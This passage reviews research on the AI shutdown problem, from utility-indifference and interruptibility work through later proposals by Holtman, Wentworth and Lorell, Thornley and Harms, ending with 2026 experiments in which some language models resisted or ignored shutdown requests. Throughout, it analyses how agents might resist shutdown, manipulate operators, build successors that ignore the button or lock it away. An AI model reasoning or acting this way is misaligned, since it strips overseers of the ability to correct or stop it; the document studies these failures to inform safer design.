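| Make 10 paperclips | People press it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Nobody presses it | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable. If the agent plans to shut down at once, nobody will press the button, and with the button's state held fixed, the agent would do better to make 10 paperclips. If it plans to make 10 paperclips, people will press the button, and with that state held fixed, it would do better to shut down. The agent can instead toss a coin to choose between these two actions. The chance of a press is then 50%, and both actions score 5, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it. A theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that a stable mixture always exists under this rule, so an agent that can randomise avoids the endless cycle.

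The agent leaves the button alone, but it performs badly. When the coin flip results in shutdown, nobody has pressed the button, and when the agent makes paperclips, people press it. It scores 0 either way, although it plans as if it would average 5. In a ten-step version, a commenter calculated an apparent score of about 5.6 and a real average of about 1.1.

Cutting the button off from its causes also stops the agent from reacting to signs that the button will be pressed. In one commenter's example, people press the button if a coin lands heads, and the agent sees the coin before making either a paperclip or a staple. A paperclip scores 3 if they press, and a staple scores 2 if they don't. The agent should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, for an average of 2.5. Under do(), it doesn't treat the coin as evidence about the button, so it always makes paperclips and averages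 1.5. In a realistic case, the agent would see its programmers heading for the button and would not start winding down its work.

The *Utility indifference* page raises only a suspicion that an agent using do() might misbehave because it gives the actual world little or no probability. Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* makes this precise. She imitates do() with a three-sided die that very rarely lands on two of its sides. On one rare side, a hidden mechanism holds the button up, and on the other it pushes the button down. The agent counts U_N in the first case, U_S in the second and nothing in the third, where the button works normally. It has no reason to press or guard the button, since force applied to the button makes no difference in the worlds it cares about.

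Like Armstrong's agent, this one takes bad bets. If the operator announces that she will press the button, it will almost certainly go down. But an agent that gives the two rare cases equal weight will still accept a bet that loses 1 if the button goes down and wins 2 if it stays up.

Yudkowsky pointed out a second problem, which is that if people press the button and it fails, they may try to stop the AI with bombs. The agent cares about worlds in which the button fails, so it has a reason to manipulate people beforehand to keep them from using the bombs. Taylor thought that telling people not to use bombs if the button fails would be brittle and unrealistic. Both problems affect the Olah–Taylor rule and a version of utility indifference, which differ in this model only in the weights they give to the two rare cases. Taylor thought a solution without causal counterfactuals would be better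 but doubted whether one exists.

### Learners that can't foresee an interruption

In 2016 Armstrong and the AI researcher Laurent Orseau studied a narrower problem, which they called interruptibility. Their agents learn from rewards which actions work, a method called reinforcement learning. An operator can interrupt an agent by forcing it to do nothing for a few rounds, and the agent should not learn to prevent this.

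Suppose a robot can take a short corridor worth 10 or a longer route worth 8. Half the time, an operator interrupts it in the corridor and it gets nothing. Sarsa, a standard learning method, values a situation by the rewards that actually follow it, so it would come to value the corridor at about 5 and take the longer route. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available there, so it continues to value the corridor at 10. Armstrong and Orseau showed that Sarsa behaves much like Q-learning if it is changed slightly to treat an interruption as if the agent had received the reward it expected from its best action. AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a reward-maximising agent, also behaves this way because it plans on the assumption that it will always take the best action in future. Armstrong and Orseau also proved that, even with interruptions, there are still some guarantees that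 these agents eventually learn to act optimally.

News reports treated this as a general solution to the off-switch problem, although neither researcher claimed that, as far as the *Utility indifference* page records. Their agents can't modify themselves, so the question of whether they would keep their shutdown code doesn't arise. According to the page, the agents are easy to interrupt because Q-learning and AIXI can't represent the possibility that someone will override their actions, and designers can easily make Sarsa overlook it. A more general intelligence would probably understand that being switched off means achieving less of its goal.

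Yudkowsky wrote in the 2014 thread that the indifference proposals assume that programmers can specify a utility function in detail and that the function can refer reliably to an outside object, such as a shutdown button, even as the AI changes how it represents the world. He did not think anyone could simply add the proposals to an AI built in some other way.

### The hard problem of corrigibility

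The repairs above are each meant to remove particular incentives. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* sets a broader aim, which is to build an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it. The programmers think the agent is incomplete and may have design errors, and that it should ask before doing anything large or strange. If an agent that shared this view calculated that some action had enormous utility, it would treat the result as a possible mistake and check with the programmers before acting.

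Ordinary uncertainty about the utility function doesn't produce this attitude. An agent that assigns probabilities to several candidate functions can choose the action with the highest average utility across them. If it believes the right function depends on its programmers, it may take them apart molecule by molecule to learn everything it can, and then proceed without them. The *Corrigibility* page also rules out an agent that predicts the ideal correction and carries it out by itself. The programmers need to observe and correct the agent directly, because its formula for learning from them may be wrong in a way it hasn't considered.

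Arbital suggests that corrigibility might nevertheless have a simple core that would be the same even if aliens were building the AI. An AI might find this core by imagining that it is prone to mistakes and is building another AI, then asking how it would want that AI to behave. The result would be difficult to test, because a system that seemed corrigible below human intelligence might interpret the same principle differently once it became more capable. The page therefore recommends the principle as a second line of defence, alongside specific safeguards such as a suspend button.

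An unsigned comment under the *Utility indifference* page argued that researchers working on indifference had lost sight of this aim. The commenter had understood corrigibility as a consequence of some kind of intellectual humility that nobody yet knew how to model. Even if indifference worked, the commenter wrote, it would address only "some of the symptoms of the underlying issue". Two other routes to a safe switch seemed more natural to the commenter. An agent could have a principled way of handling uncertainty about values, or it could adopt its users' own preferences about when it should shut down or modify itself. The commenter thought both would probably work if researchers solved the rest of the AI control problem, and that mainstream AI researchers might be more receptive to work on humility.

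The archived page shows no reply, but the hard-problem page answers part of the objection. It explains why the simplest treatments of uncertainty fail, and the concern it raises about testing is a reason to want a switch that doesn't depend on humility. It doesn't address the second route, which is to build an agent that really shares its users' preferences about shutdown. Such an agent would need no correcting term, but building one would require solving much of the control problem first, and people want an off switch in case they haven't solved it.

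## Later shutdown proposals and what they dropped, 2017 to 2026

The 2015 paper assumed a single agent that maximises one utility function, which combines a normal goal with a shutdown goal. Most researchers who have worked on the problem since 2017 have dropped some of these assumptions. A few kept them all and looked for a better correcting term.

### Better correcting terms

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke surveyed indifference methods in a 2017 paper. They distinguished between making an agent change smoothly from one goal to another and making it act as if some event could never happen.

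Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020, first released in 2019) then gave a design that he says meets all five requirements of the 2015 paper. His running example is an agent in charge of a car factory. It earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to end petrol production. After that, it loses 2 for each petrol car. In each time step it can build ten cars, or build nine and use the spare capacity to lobby the public.

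The agent earns 20 from ten petrol cars before the button press and 10 from ten electric cars after it. If one round of lobbying delays the press by one step, the agent loses 2 and gains 10, so it lobbies. In Holtman's simulations, the agent stopped lobbying when it earned exactly 2 for each electric car built after the press. At 2.5, it lobbied for an earlier press. Like Armstrong, Holtman has the agent calculate the balance itself when someone presses the button.

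Holtman's proof covers what he calls non-hostile universes. A hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features. His simulated agents also predict their toy world perfectly, so the simulations don't include learning errors. He later found a case in which an agent meets every requirement but is still less corrigible than people would like.

In the comments under Wentworth and Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth doubted that the design meets the fourth requirement, that successors must also obey shutdown commands. Suppose the agent can build a machine that makes petrol cars forever, or one that switches to electric cars after the button is pressed. Before then, the agent plans as if its normal rewards will last. Under those rewards, the first machine always earns 2 per car, while the second earns only 1 per car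 after it switches. The agent therefore builds the first machine, which ignores the button.

A defender of Holtman replied that an agent with only the basic correction would be indifferent between the two machines, but that a second term in the full design restores the incentive to build the obedient one. In Holtman's simulation, the agent declines to build an unstoppable successor. Wentworth expected his objection to apply to the full design too, but was less sure. They agreed to use the two machines as a test case but reported no result. Since neither thought the basic correction gives the agent a reason to build obedient machines, Holtman's claim to meet the fourth requirement depends on the second term.

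In November 2025, a commenter under the LessWrong post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reinvented Armstrong's approach. The commenter thought the approach fully solves the narrow problem of switching between two goals, given a known tweak to prevent managing the news. In the example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for each minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When the button is pressed, Bob receives a payment that makes up the difference in journey time. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he receives £10.

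Bob gains nothing by pressing the button after a traffic jam, because the payment is calculated from where the jam has left him. But he also won't spend any time preparing for the switch, as the commenter acknowledged. For example, he refuses a route that passes close to both places because it takes one minute longer.

The scheme therefore fails the fourth requirement, as Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper would predict. If Bob could send a messenger in his place, he wouldn't spend an extra minute finding one with a radio to receive Alice's signal.

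### Two subagents with a veto each

To meet the first four of the 2015 requirements together, Wentworth and Lorell replaced the single maximiser with two subagents. One maximises U_N under do(no press), and the other maximises U_S under do(press), so each plans as if something outside the world will set the button to its preferred state. The AI acts only if both agree, and otherwise takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

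The veto handles the 2015 construction example. The second subagent plans as if the shutdown button were certain to be pressed, so it vetoes the quick software that would leave the machines running afterward, and no correcting term offsets the harm.

Each subagent is also willing to bet all its influence on whether the button is pressed. They agree that the first will control the AI if nobody presses it and the second will if somebody does, and each expects to win. Neither has a reason to influence the button, since each plans as if nothing in the world could affect it. Wentworth and Lorell were least confident of this last step, because bets with outsiders might give the AI a reason to interfere with the button. For a button that people can press at any time, they proposed one subagent for each possible time of the first press and another for no press at all.

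Critics focused on the false beliefs. One commenter pointed out that the AI would bet that the button's state has nothing to do with the person pressing it, and would lose money to anyone who knew better. Taylor had found a similar weakness in earlier agents that use do(). A reply to the commenter suggested adding a subagent that has accurate beliefs and cares only about winning the AI's internal bets. It remained unclear whether this would bring back an incentive to influence the button.

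Another commenter worried that a subagent would veto worthwhile investments. Suppose doing nothing yields 0 at every step, while investing loses 1 now and yields 10 at every later step. If an early shutdown is unlikely, people would want the AI to invest. But a subagent that is certain of a shutdown at the second step expects only the loss, so it vetoes the plan. The reply was that these numbers measure U_N, and the loss might not matter under U_S.

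That answer makes U_S harder to write. It must allow useful investments but rule out anything that would make a later shutdown go badly. It must also rank some action above the default, because otherwise its subagent will veto everything.

A third objection is that people could lose access to the button. Both subagents' payoffs depend entirely on its state, so both want an accurate reading, and neither plans as if people could change that state. A commenter suggested that they would therefore put the button in a vault full of sensors, where nobody could cut its wires or block the camera. This would also keep people from pressing it, even though neither subagent had set out to do that. Wentworth and Lorell had already acknowledged that their design doesn't make the AI maintain the button or protect its operators.

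### No preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley questioned a different assumption. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he proved three theorems that apply to a wider class of agents than expected utility maximisers.

In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. If it prefers what follows when nobody presses the button, it will try to prevent a press, and if it prefers what follows a press, it will try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions:

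- The agent thinks at least one step ahead.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- It doesn't mind moving probability between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- Its ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

The second theorem shows that an agent will rarely have no preference about the button. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, so if it has no preference between two options, they are exactly tied, and improving either one breaks the tie. Suppose an agent lives either a short life or a long one, discovers between 0 and 5 facts in it, and prefers more facts when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and at most 6 of those pairs can be ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent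 prefers one of the lives and has a reason to tamper with the button.

Under the third theorem, a more patient agent will give up more to prevent a shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and doesn't care whether there is an extra step in which it finds nothing. It will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step.

The theorems do not apply to Armstrong's agents because their correcting term makes the ranking of two options depend on which other options are available. Thornley thought this approach showed some promise but noted the failures that Soares and colleagues had found.

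Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds in the street but drops it when told to. Similarly, he argues, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would have bad results, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may not want to ignore it. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike tampering, but argued that nobody could be confident that the dislike would cover every method or outweigh a large enough gain. Thorstad's objection limits what we can predict about real systems from the theorem, but it doesn't give Thornley the assurance he wants.

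Thornley's own proposal gives up complete preferences. In his ice cream example, someone might have no preference between pistachio and either mint or mint choc chip, yet still prefer mint choc chip to mint. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), he proposes training agents to have similarly incomplete preferences about their own lives. Such an agent has preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

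Suppose the agent cares about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. Resisting costs one paperclip at the first step but makes a later shutdown more likely:

| Plan | Paperclips if shutdown comes at step 2 | Paperclips if shutdown comes at step 3 | Chance that it comes at step 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

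An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares the plans separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip for either time, so it allows shutdown. It doesn't choose at random here, because both plans leave some chance of each shutdown time.

The guarantee applies only if, for every possible length of life, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good as resisting, and for at least one length it is better. If tampering with the button also brought in more paperclips, the proof might not apply. Thornley's task is also narrower than the 2015 paper's, since he doesn't require the agent to repair its button or to stay correctable as it builds other agents.

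The main objection is that an agent may find ways to act as if its preferences were complete. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes how this could happen and calls it "trammelling". Suppose people leave the button alone in half of all cases, where the agent makes one paperclip, and press it in the other half, where the agent would otherwise have made three. The agent could commit to causing a press in the first half and preventing one in the second. The button is still pressed half the time, so overall the agent hasn't traded one length of life for another. But people no longer decide when the button is pressed, and the agent now makes three paperclips instead of one whenever it stays on.

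Thornley replied in the comments that trammelling can create a preference where the agent had none, but can't reverse one it already has. In a choice like the one in the table, the agent already prefers to allow shutdown. Trammelling could change that only if the agent treated certain lengths of life as impossible at first and possible later, which he didn't expect of a competent agent. The reply works for choices like that one, where resisting leaves the agent worse off however long it lives. It doesn't by itself rule out the commitment described above, which improves the outcomes in which the agent stays on.

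Early training results come from small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game longer. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) used a reward designed to make agents vary the length of their games. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length while choosing almost evenly between lengths.

Thorstad objects that these agents choose the shorter game about half the time, even when a longer one offers far more coins. He compares them to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be better off not having paid. Thornley had answered a similar charge by noting that such reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers one of the outcomes, and his agent has no preference between lives of different lengths. This reply defends the agent's consistency, but the agent's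 owner may still want it to collect more coins.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms's *Corrigibility as Singular Target*, a 2024 series of posts, dropped the separate normal goal. It proposed building an AI whose only ultimate goal is to be corrigible, so that it has no other goal to protect from correction. In a comment on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, Harms said there are theoretical arguments that a nearly corrigible agent would become fully corrigible, and others that it would become incorrigible. He didn't know which tendency was stronger and thought researchers would have to test it. He considered building a superintelligent AI far too risky in the meantime. Another commenter objected that an AI with some different goal would behave just as well under testing, so training couldn't distinguish between them.

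### MIRI looks back

MIRI described the early work in 2025 in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The institute had run workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but "nobody came up with a really good idea". MIRI says that far less effort has gone into the problem than into string theory. It now wishes it had called the problem something like the "preference-learning problem", because it had studied the button as a simple case of value learning. It believes that any natural design for a correctable AI would probably show up in toy models, and it takes the repeated failures as a sign of trouble in real systems.

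Critics replied that the failures concern only one kind of agent. Jan Kulveit called the underlying theory of rationality a dead end. Commenters argued that it describes people, companies and language models poorly, partly because it ignores limits on computation. Another commenter thought it would take something like 20 papers, each weakening the assumptions in a different way, to justify strong confidence that the problem is hard. Defenders answered that expected utility theory is the best theory available, and that very capable agents would tend to remove any inconsistency that others could exploit.

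Thornley's theorems give some support to both sides. They show that the difficulty extends beyond expected utility maximisers, but they also identify assumptions that a designer might drop. The supplement doesn't discuss the proposals by Thornley, Holtman, or Wentworth and Lorell.

Tests on language models provide only indirect evidence about the theory. Thorstad describes experiments in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) warned 13 models of a coming shutdown while they worked through maths problems. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to comply reduced this to 2% or less in two of them, and a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining the request more fully. A colleague of Schlatter's replied that confusion about the request doesn't explain all the results. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues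 (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into records of unfinished tasks and let seven models check whether each request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of task. Some confirmed that a request was genuine and still put their unfinished work first, much as the coffee robot would. Others called the request suspicious or gave no reason, and a stated reason doesn't establish what caused the behaviour. These tests show that current models don't always stop when told to, but not whether they weigh the value of running against the value of stopping, as the agents in the theory do. The low rates also don't show that a more capable agent would leave its off switch alone.
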